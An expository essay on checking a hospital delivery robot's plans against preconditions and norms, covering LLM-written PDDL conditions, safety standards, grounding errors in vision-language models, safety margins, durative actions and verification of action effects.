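Data from trials can reveal conditions that nobody thought of if the relevant situation occurs. If a condition matters in one delivery out of 1,000, 100 trials have about a 90% chance of including no such case. Norms are harder to learn this way than preconditions. A robot that leaves a basket in front of an exit has still collected the laundry, so if the data records only success or failure, the trial counts as a success. People could supply the missing norm by correcting the robot, but only after someone has seen the mistake.

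A language model can write conditions much faster than an engineer. Rivera, Byrd and colleagues (2024), in *ConceptAgent*, gave a model the names and descriptions of ten robot actions and had it write their preconditions in PDDL. A human expert had written 42 preconditions for the same actions. The model wrote 38, and 37 of these matched the expert's. (The paper puts the number of missing preconditions at six, although 42 minus 37 is five.)

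The expert's list may be incomplete too, so this comparison cannot detect a condition that both the expert and the model missed. The model also had to build its preconditions from 17 predicates in its instructions, such as whether an object is open, breakable or filled with liquid. None concerned ownership, permission or a person's identity, so the model could not have written the hospital's identity norm.

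Rivera and colleagues argue that a missing precondition leaves the robot no worse off than without any check, while a wrong one can interfere with planning. This seems right for actions that would simply fail, but less convincing for norms, because staff who trust the check may stop looking for violations themselves.

The conditions helped somewhat in a test on 40 simulated household tasks. Before each action, a program checked the conditions and reported any false ones to the planning model. The robot completed two tasks without the conditions and five with them. When the system also searched through alternative plans, it completed two without the conditions and ten with them. With so few tasks, these figures are only a rough indication.

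### What ISO 13482 requires

Safety standards are a more systematic source, because committees compile their lists of hazards from experience with many machines. The main standard for robots that work around people outside factories is ISO 13482, published in 2014 for personal care robots. A draft second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), extends it to service robots in general, including professional ones. In June 2026, ISO still listed the new edition as a final draft awaiting approval. Both editions exclude medical devices, so whether they apply to the hospital robot depends partly on how regulators classify it.

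The clause list that SFS, the Finnish standards association, publishes for the 2014 edition begins with risk assessment, in which the manufacturer identifies hazards and estimates their risks. Later clauses give safety requirements and protective measures for each type of hazard, such as those from the robot's battery, shape and motion. One clause covers hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions. BSI's *Robotics application of ISO 13482 safety related test methods* describes a companion report that gives tests for the reliability of autonomous decisions.

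The 2024 draft has a similar clause on autonomous decisions. For most hazards, the draft covers inherently safe design first, then safeguards, then information for users, and finally how to verify the result. Its wording also separates norms from abilities, since in ISO's usage "shall" indicates a requirement, "may" a permission, and "can" a possibility or capability. But the requirements apply to the manufacturer and supplier, whereas a program that checks plans needs conditions on the robot's actions.

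Take the draft's clause on instability while carrying loads. To use it in the hospital's check, an engineer has to decide:

- which actions it concerns, for example "go from x to y" but perhaps also "take m into tray";
- which predicate expresses the danger, such as "load secured" or "floor level";
- whether the predicate must be true only when the action starts or throughout the journey;
- how the robot will find out whether it is true.

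The engineer may also conclude that no condition is needed because a lower tray removes the hazard. For a hazard such as an overheating battery, the plan may have no action to attach a condition to. Sometimes the number needed for a condition is also missing. ISO (2014) warned that no exhaustive, internationally recognized data existed on pain or injury limits in collisions, so the 2014 edition could not supply a safe speed for every action. SafeGate's hazard library also required people to turn hazards into conditions by hand.

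Even a complete translation would leave out some of the hospital's norms. The draft mainly covers human safety, and none of its clause headings mentions escape routes or patient identity. The hospital has to take these norms from fire regulations and its own rules on medicine.

### A fixed list compared with a search for problems

If nobody can complete the list in advance, a program could look for problems in the scene before each action. *RAIDER* compared this approach with a fixed list of preconditions on 260 cases in AI2-THOR, the household simulator that Obi and colleagues also used for SafePlan. Each case combined a scene with a request for one action, such as picking up an object or switching it off. The fixed list covered seven actions and gave each three or four preconditions.

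The alternative was an agent based on GPT-4o. It first worked out which objects the request referred to. Then it wrote questions about what might prevent the action, answered them by calling tools that measured distances or looked up what the robot was holding, and either reported a problem or approved the action. The tools took much of their information directly from the simulator, so sensing errors had little effect on the result.

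The table gives the share of cases that each method explained correctly.

| Situation | Fixed list | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| several objects match the request | 0% | 100% |
| object out of reach | 0% | 85.7% |
| object obstructed | 0% | 75.0% |
| object not present | 13.6% | 90.9% |
| object in the wrong state, such as already off | 16.1% | 96.8% |
| object unsuitable for the action | 26.3% | 68.4% |
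| problem with the robot, such as a full hand | 63.0% | 85.2% |
| no problem | 46.2% | 92.3% |

The list scored zero on reach and obstruction because it had no entry for either. An engineer could easily add both, so these zeros reflect this particular list more than fixed lists in general. The list also could not handle freely worded requests or indirect descriptions such as "the fruit to the left of the bowl". This probably explains why it scored low on missing objects even though it had a precondition for them. The hospital robot's plans already name each action and object, so a fixed list would be at less of a disadvantage there.

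The agent explained 88.8% of all cases correctly. In 47.4% of its failures, it had skipped a necessary check, such as whether something was in front of the object. When the developers removed the step of writing questions first, the success rate fell by 17.5 percentage points. The agent was told to ask only questions that its tools could answer, so it probably won't look for a hazard that no tool measures.

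In a demonstration, a real robot had to bring medicine to a patient using a PDDL plan of four actions. Before each action, the agent looked for problems. A chair blocked the way to the counter, the counter held two medicines, and the right one was 10 centimetres too far away. The robot then failed to recognize the patient, and at the handover the patient was not looking at the robot. The hospital robot's table of actions includes none of these conditions.

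When the robot failed to recognize the patient, the agent treated this as an obstacle to approaching them. The robot continued once the patient had identified themselves. A hospital might not accept a patient's word as an identity check. The 260 simulated cases did not test such norms either, since every problem in them was an ambiguity or something that prevented the action.

### Norms that nobody stated

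Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, tested whether planners follow unstated norms. They built 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In every scene, the agent could reach its goal by either following or breaking a social norm. For example, it might have to reach a bin across the road, with a pedestrian crossing in view. The instruction gave only the goal, but the image showed that the norm was relevant.

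GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each planned for all the scenes, for a total of 1,650 trials. When no norm was mentioned, they reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. The most common outcome, in 779 trials (47%), was reaching the goal while breaking the norm. A test that measured only whether the robot finished its task would have counted these trials as successes.

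Zhao and colleagues then repeated the trials with a general reminder (for example, to follow traffic rules) and with the specific rule (for example, to use the crossing).

| Guidance | Norm followed | Norm followed and goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| general reminder | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| specific rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

Naming the norm had the largest effect where planners had almost never followed it unprompted. Compliance rose from 0.7% to 71.3% for not entering someone's bedroom without permission, and from 0% to 42.7% for washing dishes after use. At the road crossing, compliance hardly changed, from 37.3% to 38.7%. Sometimes the planners followed the rule but failed the task. When they had to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation, the specific rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials that satisfied both the norm and the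 goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%.

These results support writing norms down formally. A planner given a rule may still fail to follow it, whereas a program that checks plans applies the rule every time, as long as the necessary facts are in the state. *NormAct* did not test such a program, though, and the program would not detect violations of norms missing from its list.

Planners often lack a fact about the scene rather than knowledge of the norm. With Gemini 3 Pro, a written description of the relevant objects raised compliance from 21.6% to 67.1%, while five general norms retrieved from a collection of about 150,000 raised it only to 24.5%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that planners mainly need help identifying the relevant evidence. The comparison somewhat favours the descriptions, because some of them come close to stating the norm. For example, the description for the bedroom task adds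 that the agent should consider whether to enter even though the door is open. Also, nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant to the scene.

The test's rules for scoring compliance also have omissions. In one task, a person stands near a toy that the agent wants, and the agent complies if it speaks to the person before taking the toy. An agent that silently waited for the person to leave before taking the toy would fail, although many people would consider this polite. The simulated tasks were also short, and Zhao and colleagues note that their norms are not culturally universal.

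### Deferring to a person

A defender of the check could reply that the list does not need to be complete, because the program can stop and ask a person whenever it meets a hazard that is not on the list. Staff can then add the hazard, so the list improves with use.

This takes time and produces errors even when nothing is wrong. In *RAIDER*'s test, the agent took 4.5 seconds per action on average, or about 27 seconds for a six-action plan. It also gave the wrong result for 7.7% of the actions that had no problem. If each of these errors caused a stop, and errors on different actions were independent, about 38% of harmless six-action plans would stop at least once. With 100 such deliveries a day, nurses would have to deal with about 38 that stopped unnecessarily, and they might start approving requests without reading them.

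A good explanation makes a justified interruption less disruptive. When *RAIDER* gave a language model the agent's explanation of a problem, the model found a valid way to continue in 85.1% of cases, compared with 36.8% when it received only a description of the scene. Some of these solutions were precise questions to a person, such as which of two objects to pick up. The test included only problems the agent had already explained correctly.

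Deferral does not help when the program fails to notice a hazard. When *RAIDER*'s agent skipped a necessary check, it had no reason to ask anyone. In *NormAct*, Zhao and colleagues found that the planner's most common error without guidance was failing to recognize the relevant norm, which happened in 47.3% of all trials. A planner that treats a bedroom as an ordinary room, for example, will not ask permission to enter it.

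The hospital could use a stricter rule that stops the robot whenever an object or one of its properties is missing from the description, without relying on anyone or anything to notice a hazard. This would catch a mop bucket whose size nobody had recorded, but it would interrupt the robot much more often. It would not have caught the problem with the original laundry basket, because the basket, the corridor and the exit were all in the description and only the rule connecting them was missing.

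## Whether a declared condition is true in the world

Even if the hospital's descriptions and norms leave nothing out, the program can still approve a forbidden handover, because it compares the plan with a state whose facts come from sensors and learned models. If a scanner misreads a wristband, the program applies the norms correctly to a false fact. This kind of mistake, in which sensing or prediction gets the truth of a predicate wrong, is called a grounding error.

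In the table of actions, "check identity of p in r" always makes "identity of p checked" true. On a real ward, the person can pass or fail this test, and the predicate should become true only if they pass. The pre-execution check treats the test as passed, so the safety of an approved plan depends on how reliable the test is.

### One wrong handover a day

These figures are invented for illustration. The robot makes 200 handovers a day, and without an identity test 5% would go to the wrong person. The test accepts 95% of the right people and 10% of the wrong ones.

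| | Test passes | Test blocks |
|---|---|---|
| right person (190 a day) | 180.5 | 9.5 |
| wrong person (10 a day) | 1 | 9 |

Each day, the robot would give medicine to one wrong person and refuse it to nine or ten people who should have received it. A nurse who came to resolve a refusal would find the right patient there about half the time.

As with SafePlan's refusals, these proportions depend on how common the dangerous cases are. If only 0.5% of handovers would go to the wrong person, the same test would let one of these through every ten days, but 11 of every 12 handovers it blocked would have gone to the right person. An engineer can make the test stricter, for instance by requiring a closer match between a face and a photograph, but it will then also block more handovers to the right person. The hospital needs a more accurate test to reduce both kinds of error.

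### Errors over a whole plan

The six-action plan has 14 preconditions, and the two norms add one condition each. If all 16 conditions are true, the robot reads each correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it would read all 16 correctly in 0.99¹⁶, or 85%, of plans. Of 200 harmless plans a day, about 30 would stop because the robot misread a true condition as false. At 95% accuracy per reading, it would read all 16 correctly in only 44% of plans.

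By contrast, a plan with one false condition is wrongly approved whenever the robot misreads that condition, however well it reads the others. Adding conditions about the tray or the cabinet therefore does nothing to stop the robot from giving medicine to the wrong patient.

A second test of the same fact can help. If the robot scans the wristband and also compares the face with a photograph, and each test independently passes 10% of the wrong people, only 1% of them pass both. The hospital would have one wrong handover every ten days instead of one a day. But the robot would also block more of the right patients, because each must pass both tests and about 18 a day would fail at least one.

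But the 1% rate holds only if the two tests' errors are independent. If one camera reads both the wristband and the face, a dark room may make both tests go wrong together. If the second test passes half of the wrong people the first passed, the joint rate is 5%, or one wrong handover every two days. If it passes all of them, the rate is no lower than with the first test alone.

Errors within a plan can also depend on one another. The first four actions each require the robot to be at the station, so if it is mistaken about its position, it misreads all four conditions. As a result, fewer plans contain an error than the formula predicts, but the errors in an affected plan agree with one another, so comparing the readings will not reveal them.

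### Asking a vision-language model

Engineers used to build a separate detector for each predicate. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can in principle replace them all. In *Grounding Classical Task Planners via Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2023) used templates to turn each declared condition into a question for the model. A robot must be holding an object before it can place it on another, so the question before that action was whether the object was in the robot's hand. After the robot washed a plate, the question was whether the plate was clean.

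The model, ViLBERT, was right about preconditions 53 to 70% of the time in three household tasks, and about effects 60 to 79% of the time. When the question was only whether the action was possible or had succeeded, accuracy was mostly below 50%. Asking about the specific conditions clearly improved accuracy, although only a fifth of the images were real photographs and the rest came from an image generator. A poor check can be worse than no check, since a planner that used no camera completed more tasks than the versions whose questions only named the action.

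ViLBERT's output sometimes placed an apple both on the table and in the robot's hand. Because of such contradictions, Zhang and colleagues had the robot replan only if most of an action's conditions appeared false. A hospital could not use this rule for norms. A medicine handover might require that the robot and the patient are in the room, the medicine is in the tray, and the patient's identity has been checked. If only the identity check were missing, the robot would still hand over the medicine, because three of the four conditions would be true.

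In *ViPlan*, Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) tested newer models in the same role. A classical planner wrote the plan, and the model answered yes-no questions about the preconditions before each action and the effects after it. When an answer did not match the plan, the model read the whole state again and the planner made a new plan. With the five best open models, this method solved 46% of block-stacking tasks but 5% of simulated household tasks. Models that chose the actions themselves solved 9% of the block-stacking tasks and 34% of the household tasks.

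Accuracy on individual predicates explains much of the difference. In block-stacking, the stronger models could almost always tell which block was to the left of another, but household predicates were harder. GPT-5.2, which Merler and colleagues ran for comparison, had these shares of correct answers.

| Predicate | Simple tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| robot is holding the object | 86% | 95% | 98% |
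| object is on top of another | 84% | 94% | 94% |
| object is inside another | 67% | 94% | 88% |
| object is next to another | 52% | 64% | 73% |
| object is open | 59% | 53% | 53% |
| object is within reach | 49% | 42% | 63% |

A score of 53% is poor for a robot that has to know whether a cabinet is open. LLaVA-OneVision 7B, a far smaller model, scored between 64 and 84% on the same predicate, so a hospital cannot infer a model's accuracy on the hospital's own predicates from the model's general strength. One episode could require up to 120 answers. Even with 99% accuracy and independent errors, all 120 would be correct in only about 30% of such episodes.

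In this test, a wrong "no" could leave the planner with no way forward, while a wrong "yes" made the robot attempt an action that the simulator then refused. In a hospital, an unmet physical precondition also blocks the action, since a robot that wrongly believes the cabinet is unlocked will pull at a locked door. A norm does not physically block the action, so a wrong "yes" about identity leads directly to the violation.

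In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a model on robot failures to judge both plans and completed actions. They made over 36,000 examples by altering successful recordings and plans. On three sets of real recordings not used in training, the model judged 77 to 86% of actions correctly, compared with 77 to 80% for GPT-4o.

The advantage disappeared on a wider test. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) had 13 models judge whether each of 2,197 attempts at manipulation tasks, collected from 14 public sources, had succeeded. Each model's score is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 50%. Guardian scored 63% and GPT-4o 69%. Guardian reached 85%, the best of all 13 models, on recordings that Pacaud and colleagues had prepared in the same way as some of Guardian's training data. It scored 50% on recordings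 of a different robot arm.

*Pre-VLA* (2026) describes a trained module that screens short sequences of arm movements before the arm carries them out. It reports that the module let through 2% of invalid movements on a separate test set from LIBERO, a robot benchmark. This is far better than any general model did in *FailBench*, but on a different task. Here too, a hospital would have to measure the rate again on its own ward.

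The best model in *FailBench*, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%, or about one wrong verdict in four. The models did well when success depended on which object had moved, but scored close to chance when it depended on contact. No model scored above 60% on assembly tasks, such as inserting a peg. Navasardyan and colleagues examined Gemma 4's reasoning and found that it leaned towards "success" when the evidence was ambiguous, and that more reasoning did not correct this. Stronger general models have come out since, but they may show the same pattern of errors.

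Whether a bolt has caught depends on contact, and the point of contact may occupy a few dozen pixels in a picture of the whole room. Cropping the image to the decisive region raised Gemini's score by only 2.3 points. A switch inside the cabinet's lock would be cheaper and far more reliable than any of these models, but such a sensor is harder to find for "p is awake" or "the exit is clear".

Asking several models does not solve the problem, because their errors overlap. Eleven of the 13 models were wrong about the same 59 attempts. If the models had made errors independently at their individual rates, even one such case would almost never occur. A majority vote of the best three models scored 78%, compared with 76% for the best model alone. If those three models had the same individual scores but independent errors, the vote would have scored roughly 83%.

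### A forbidden cell on a simulated table

Waldner and colleagues measured how grounding errors affect a robot that checks norms before it acts. Their simulated arm must keep a cube out of the centre cell unless a sign is green. The arm pushes the 9-centimetre cube from one outer cell to the opposite one on a grid of nine cells, each 13.3 centimetres wide. If the sign is yellow, the arm must first bring the cube to a check-in cell. The sign then turns green, or red if the cube has already been in the centre. If it turns red, the arm must stop.

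The arm receives a camera image and its own joint positions, but not the position of the cube. It tests each candidate push in four steps:

1. A learned model turns the image and the joint positions into a list of numbers.
2. A second part of the model predicts how that list will change if the arm makes the push.
3. A small program, called a probe, reads the cube's future position from the predicted list.
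4. If that position is illegal under the rules now in force, the program flags the push.

The planner looks up to three pushes ahead. The arm makes the first push of the chosen plan, then the planner starts again from a new image. Waldner and colleagues compared an agent that ignores the flags, one that discards every flagged push, and one that accepts a flagged push if it brings the cube more than half a cell closer to the goal. Each agent attempted 400 episodes. An episode counted as compliant only if no part of the cube entered an illegal cell.

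The agent that discarded flagged pushes complied in 64.7% of episodes, 5.9 times as often as the agent that ignored the flags. But it reached the goal in only 66.2% of episodes, while the agent that ignored the flags almost always reached it. The rules affected where the cube went. When the agent that discarded flagged pushes could move the cube into the centre, it did so 7.4% of the time if the centre was forbidden and 53.5% of the time if the sign was green.

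To find out how much of the shortfall came from perception, Waldner and colleagues gave the same planner and rules the true positions from the simulator. Compliance rose by 28.3 points to 93%, so that difference is due to errors in predicting and reading the position. The average error was 3.1 centimetres, about a quarter of a cell, but one push in ten had an error of at least 6.7 centimetres, and one in a hundred had an error of at least 19 centimetres, more than a whole cell.

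Grounding errors also triggered duties that did not apply. The program derived a duty for the obedient agent to move the cube out of the centre 129 times, and in 68 of them (53%) the cube was not there. The compliance score does not count these mistakes, because an unnecessary repair breaks no rule. In the hospital, the corresponding duty is to alert the pharmacy about an open cabinet, and at the same error rate more than half of those alerts would concern a locked one.

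The rules caused few difficulties. Each verdict took 16.6 milliseconds, while the planner spent 12.5 seconds on each executed push. In another experiment, Waldner and colleagues added a rule midway through each episode that the cube must return to its starting cell. In 152 of 400 episodes, the cube was in the centre when the rule was added, usually because a green sign had allowed it in. The new rule got the cube out by the next step in 114 of those episodes.

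The program logged the rule and the facts behind every verdict, so Waldner and colleagues could compare the log with the simulator and tell errors of perception from errors of reasoning. A hospital can keep the same log but has no simulator to compare it with, so someone would have to check the facts by hand for a sample of deliveries. The experiment was also simpler than a hospital ward, with one cube that could not rotate and no people.

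### Safety margins

A robot can compensate for position errors of a few centimetres by keeping at least that far from what is forbidden. Waldner and colleagues enlarged the cube's outline in the test, so the program flagged any push that would bring the cube within a set distance of the centre cell. With a margin of 4 centimetres, compliance rose from 64.7% to 88.7%, closing most of the gap to the compliance achieved with perfect perception. Success also rose, because an agent that breaks the rule gets a red sign and has to stop.

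The grid is too small for a margin much larger than 4 centimetres, which already leaves only 9.3 centimetres of an outer cell for a 9-centimetre cube. Covering 99% of the errors would take a margin of 19 centimetres. The forbidden area would then extend beyond the edge of the grid on every side, and the agent would comply perfectly but never move the cube. Waldner and colleagues leave the choice of the best margin to future work.

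Conformal prediction, a statistical method recommended for large errors, sets the margin from recorded errors. For instance, an engineer measures 99 errors and takes the 95th smallest as the margin. If the next case comes from the same conditions, its error will be within the margin at least 95% of the time. However, a fixed margin is too wide in easy cases and too narrow in hard ones. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) develops a version whose margin shrinks in easy cases and grows in hard ones while keeping the same guarantee.

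The guarantee is an average over all cases. A 95% rate could mean 99% for nine patients in ten and about 60% for the tenth, perhaps because that patient's face is bandaged. The guarantee also no longer holds if conditions change, for example when the hospital replaces the lamps. Margins can only be applied to quantities such as distance, speed or weight. Identity is not a quantity, so the engineer has to work with probabilities when checking whether someone is patient p.

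### Probabilities and thresholds

A program's probabilities are calibrated if, among all the cases to which it assigns 90%, the condition is true in 90%. With calibrated probabilities, the hospital can choose the threshold from the costs of the two mistakes. Let q be the probability that the condition is false. Stopping is the better choice if

q > (cost of a needless stop) / (cost of a needless stop + cost of a wrong approval)

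If a wrong handover is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should stop whenever q is above 1%.

*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a check with an adjustable threshold for programs that carry out office tasks on a computer. Before each step that changes something, a vision-language model answers whether the step should run now. The program blocks the step if the probability of "no" reaches the threshold, which was 0.78 in the test, so a step could run even when the model gave "no" a probability of 70%. Suh and colleagues chose the threshold with a calibration set, so the model's figure need not be a true probability, but a hospital would be very unlikely to choose such a lenient threshold for checking identity.

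At this threshold, one of the two models tested wrongly blocked at most 8.4% of correct runs but passed 17 of the 24 steps it should have blocked. The other passed only 6 of the 24 but wrongly blocked between 9.4% and 25% of correct runs. With only 24 such steps, the miss rates are rough, but even the stricter model passed a quarter of them. Changing the threshold lets the hospital trade one kind of error for the other, but it doesn't make a model better at telling good steps from bad ones.

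A planner can also take this uncertainty into account. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) proposes collecting the most likely states until their total probability passes a threshold, then finding one plan that works from all of them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the cabinet is locked and, independently, a 95% chance that p is in room 4. The two states in which p is in room 4 have a total probability of 95%. With a threshold of 90%, the plan must work whether or not the cabinet is locked, but it need not work if p is elsewhere. The method guarantees that the collection includes the true state only if the model's answers about each predicate are accurate enough, and GPT-5.2's answers about open objects would not be.

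Another option is to gather more evidence. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025), the planner attaches a confidence to each predicate and keeps looking until the confidence is high enough. The proof that this eventually succeeds assumes calibrated probabilities and a constant reduction in uncertainty with every look. The second assumption may not hold if p is lying facing the wall, because ten more pictures from the doorway would reduce the uncertainty very little.

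*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains that when perception is randomly wrong, either the requirement or the guarantee has to be probabilistic. For example, the norm "the cabinet must be locked" becomes "the cabinet must be locked with a probability of at least 99.9%". The pharmacist who wrote the original rule did not specify a probability, so someone has to take responsibility for the one the engineer chooses.

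### Facts the robot cannot observe

Treating a missing predicate as false is safe when a norm requires that fact. For example, if "identity of p checked" is missing, the robot is not allowed to hand over the medicine. The same rule is unsafe when a norm forbids the fact, because an exit that no sensor has examined counts as clear. A third value, "unknown", avoids this problem if the hospital allows an action only when the required facts are known to be true and the forbidden ones are known to be false.

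Existing systems often fill the gap in other ways. In the household tasks of *ViPlan*, the simulator supplied the facts that the robot's camera could not show, so the success rate was low even with more help than a real robot would get. In *HumanCLAW* (2026), a vision-language model controls a body through skills such as walking and climbing stairs. Some skills have checks, but a skill whose precondition cannot be judged from the body's viewpoint has none, so the system in effect treats that precondition as true. For instance, the body can step backwards although nothing has established that the space behind it is free.

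The third value, "unknown", helps only if the sensor or model returns it when the evidence is insufficient. Insufficient evidence is easy to detect when a camera faces the wrong way. It is harder to detect when a vision-language model has an unclear picture, because such models tend to answer "success" when the evidence is ambiguous. Using "unknown" also interrupts the robot's work, since it must now stop or go and look whenever it has not checked an exit.

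### One rule, several faithful readings

Even with perfect sensors, someone has to decide what a predicate means in physical terms. Waldner and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from perception. Their rule against the centre cell could cover the cube's midpoint or its whole footprint, and it could apply only where the cube comes to rest or along the entire path. They rescored the same episodes for this one rule under all four readings.

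| Agent | Midpoint, at rest | Midpoint, whole path | Footprint, at rest | Footprint, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| discards flagged pushes | 97.8% | 94.8% | 83.3% | 65.5% |
| accepts them for enough progress | 68.0% | 55.7% | 49.7% | 44.8% |
| ignores the flags | 35.2% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 11.3% |

The choice of reading alone changes the obedient agent's score by 32.3 points, more than the difference between learned and perfect perception. A manufacturer could truthfully report 98% or 66% for the same behaviour. The three agents rank in the same order under every reading, so their ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage. Nobody reran the episodes, so the table does not show how the agents would behave if they planned under another reading. A planner that looks for short routes would probably use whatever freedom the reading gave it. Under the midpoint reading, it could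 push the cube along the boundary with almost half of the cube in the forbidden cell.

The columns for resting positions matter for any check that tests only the states between actions. In about 18% of the obedient agent's episodes, the cube's footprint entered the centre cell only while the cube was moving between resting places, so such a check would miss the entry. The hospital robot's action "go from station to room 4" also has only one state before it and one after it. If the route runs through the children's ward, neither state includes that fact, and a norm against bringing certain drugs there would need an additional predicate for the route.

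Waldner and colleagues propose that each rule should come with the physical test that its authors had in mind, so that an auditor can see the engineer's choice. For the cabinet norm, the hospital might specify that:

- "locked" means that a switch in the lock reports the bolt fully extended;
- the reading is no more than two seconds old;
- "leaves the station" means that any part of the robot crosses a line on the floor;
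- the switch wrongly reports a locked cabinet in fewer than one in 10,000 trials.

Agreeing on a test in advance brings out disagreements early, since the pharmacist can object to the line on the floor before the robot arrives. It also ties the norm to particular equipment, so a hospital whose cabinet has a shutter instead of a bolt must write and measure a new test. An agreed test may also fail to capture the purpose of the rule. For example, a bolt can extend fully while the door is ajar, and the switch would then indicate that the cabinet is locked even though anyone could open it.

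## Changes during execution and the check of effects

The robot can break a norm even if every fact was right when the program checked the plan, because the ward changes while the robot works. Suppose the program has approved the six-action plan. The robot turns the lock on the cabinet but the bolt doesn't catch, so the declared effect never occurs. On the way to room 4, the robot bumps over a door sill and the tray tips, so "m in tray" becomes false halfway through the journey. On another delivery, the robot checks p's identity, but then p goes to the bathroom, and a visitor comes in and sits on the bed. "p in room 4" is no longer true at the handover, and the robot gives the medicine to the visitor.

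In the visitor's case, "identity of p checked" stays in the state because no action in the table deletes it. An engineer could replace it with "the person in front of the robot is p" and have the program delete that fact whenever the camera no longer detects the person.

A shorter gap between check and action also helps. If something relevant changes in room 4 once an hour on average, at random moments, the chance of a change is about 15% within ten minutes of a check and 0.8% within 30 seconds. The robot should therefore recheck an action's conditions just before acting. This would detect that the patient is missing, but not the problems with the tray or the bolt, which arise after the action has begun.

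### Conditions that must hold throughout an action

The table of actions leaves out what happens in the middle of a journey. PDDL2.1, an extension of the planning language by Fox and Long, adds durative actions, which take time. Its definition, *PDDL2.1* (2011), lets an engineer require a condition when the action starts, throughout the action, or when it ends. Logical effects occur at the start or the end. A journey with medicine in the tray could look like this:

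```
(:durative-action carry
  :parameters (?m - medicine ?x ?y - place)
  :duration (= ?duration 90)
  :condition (and (at start (robot-at ?x))
                  (at start (in-tray ?m))
                  (over all (in-tray ?m))
                  (at end (in-tray ?m)))
  :effect (and (at start (not (robot-at ?x)))
               (at end (robot-at ?y))))
```

The condition on the tray appears three times because "over all" excludes the first and last moments of the action, as *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019) points out. The timing of effects also matters for norms. Here the robot stops being at the station as soon as it sets off, so the norm about the locked cabinet applies during the whole journey. If the engineer had put both effects at the end, the robot would count as being at the station until it reached room 4, and a check could miss that the cabinet was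 open for 90 seconds.

Some conditions matter only for part of an action. During a handover, p's hand has to be under the medicine only when the gripper opens. *The Case for Durative Actions*, a 2011 commentary, criticizes PDDL2.1 because it cannot express a condition on a chosen part of an action, or an effect at an arbitrary moment within it. Fox and Long proposed splitting the action into smaller ones. According to the commentary, this is exceptionally cumbersome, and an agent may not have separate control over the smaller actions.

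A planner uses "over all" conditions to avoid scheduling another action that would remove the medicine during the journey, but it cannot predict that a door sill will tip the tray. To detect the tipping, the robot needs a runtime monitor, a program that tests conditions while the robot carries out the plan.

The action scripts in *Can you do this?* are written for such a monitor. Besides preconditions, each script has operating conditions, which must be true throughout the action. For a small humanoid robot's dance, the preconditions are that its arms are down and its head is straight, and the operating condition is that it is standing. Before each step, the program checks the preconditions and whether the step would lead to a forbidden state. It then checks the operating conditions while the robot moves and the postconditions afterwards. If an operating condition fails, the failure postconditions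 describe the resulting state. For "lock cabinet", these could be "cabinet not locked" and "lock needs attention", which would give the planner an accurate state to start from.

Testing a condition may require an action. The hospital robot might have to pull on the cabinet door to find out whether the bolt has caught, or lift a blanket to see a wristband. These test actions also need to go through the norm check, since a patient may object to having the blanket lifted.

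In *Reasoning about the Executability of Goal-Plan Trees*, Yao, de Silva and Logan call the conditions that must hold during an action "in-conditions". If one becomes false, the action is aborted as failed. For actions with several possible outcomes, they call a postcondition necessary if it belongs to every outcome and contingent if it belongs to only some. If the bolt sometimes fails to catch, "cabinet locked" is only a contingent postcondition of "lock cabinet", and a cautious program would not let the robot leave until a sensor had confirmed that the cabinet was locked.

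### EvoPlan's executor

*EvoPlan* publishes the procedure by which its robot carries out one action:

1. The program tests the action's preconditions in its record of the world. If one is false, it reports a failure and the robot does not move.
2. Navigation software turns the action into a route, a series of points on a map that marks obstacles.
3. The program scores the route against a formula about distances, speeds and times.
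4. If the score is negative, it reports a failure and the planner has to find another plan.
5. Otherwise, it sends the route to the robot, which drives.
6. The program adds the action's declared effects to its record.

The formula in line 3 is in signal temporal logic, which describes how measured quantities may change over time. An evolutionary search fitted it to recordings of people steering robots along pavements by remote control, using altered versions of those recordings as bad examples. The formula has 17 clauses, each of which must always be true. One requires the robot to stay at least 0.483 metres from anything else. The score for this clause is the smallest distance on the route minus 0.483, so a route that passes 0.70 metres from a bed scores about 0.22, and one that passes at 0.40 metres scores about −0.08.

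While the robot drives, a monitor repeats the test on the robot's measured movements and can respond in two ways. The fast response marks the area around a person as an obstacle and sends the navigation goal again. The slow one reports a fact such as "route blocked" to the planner, which makes a new plan. On a real robot in an office, the fast response took a median of 0.22 seconds and the slow one 18 seconds. In those runs, the monitor tested only a fixed distance of one metre, not the learned formula. The robot once came within 2.5 centimetres of a person who had stepped into its path, but did not touch them.

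All this covers how the robot moves. In line 6, the program doesn't measure whether the action achieved its purpose. For *EvoPlan*'s robot, which mostly drives from place to place, the risk is moderate because the navigation software tracks its position, although one simulated run ended 0.55 metres short of the final goal. For "lock cabinet", the same line would be much more dangerous. If the bolt doesn't catch, the program still records "cabinet locked", and the errors then build on one another:

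- The norm about leaving the station passes, because the program tests it against the record.
- The constraint that the cabinet stay locked during the round also passes.
- The duty to alert the pharmacy never comes into force, because the record contains no violation.
- The log describes the delivery as compliant.

Testing preconditions more often would not help, because every test would rely on the same false fact. If the bolt fails one time in fifty and the robot makes 200 deliveries a day, the robot leaves the cabinet open about four times a day without an alert.

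### Checking effects

The remedy is to measure the effect before recording it, an idea nearly as old as STRIPS. In 1971, Richard Fikes wrote PLANEX, a program that carried out STRIPS plans on a robot and compared the outcome of each action with what the plan predicted. It stored the plan in a triangular table showing which actions produced the conditions that later actions needed. By the mid-1980s, researchers were also working on error recovery and on how a program could generate sensor requests to verify a plan.

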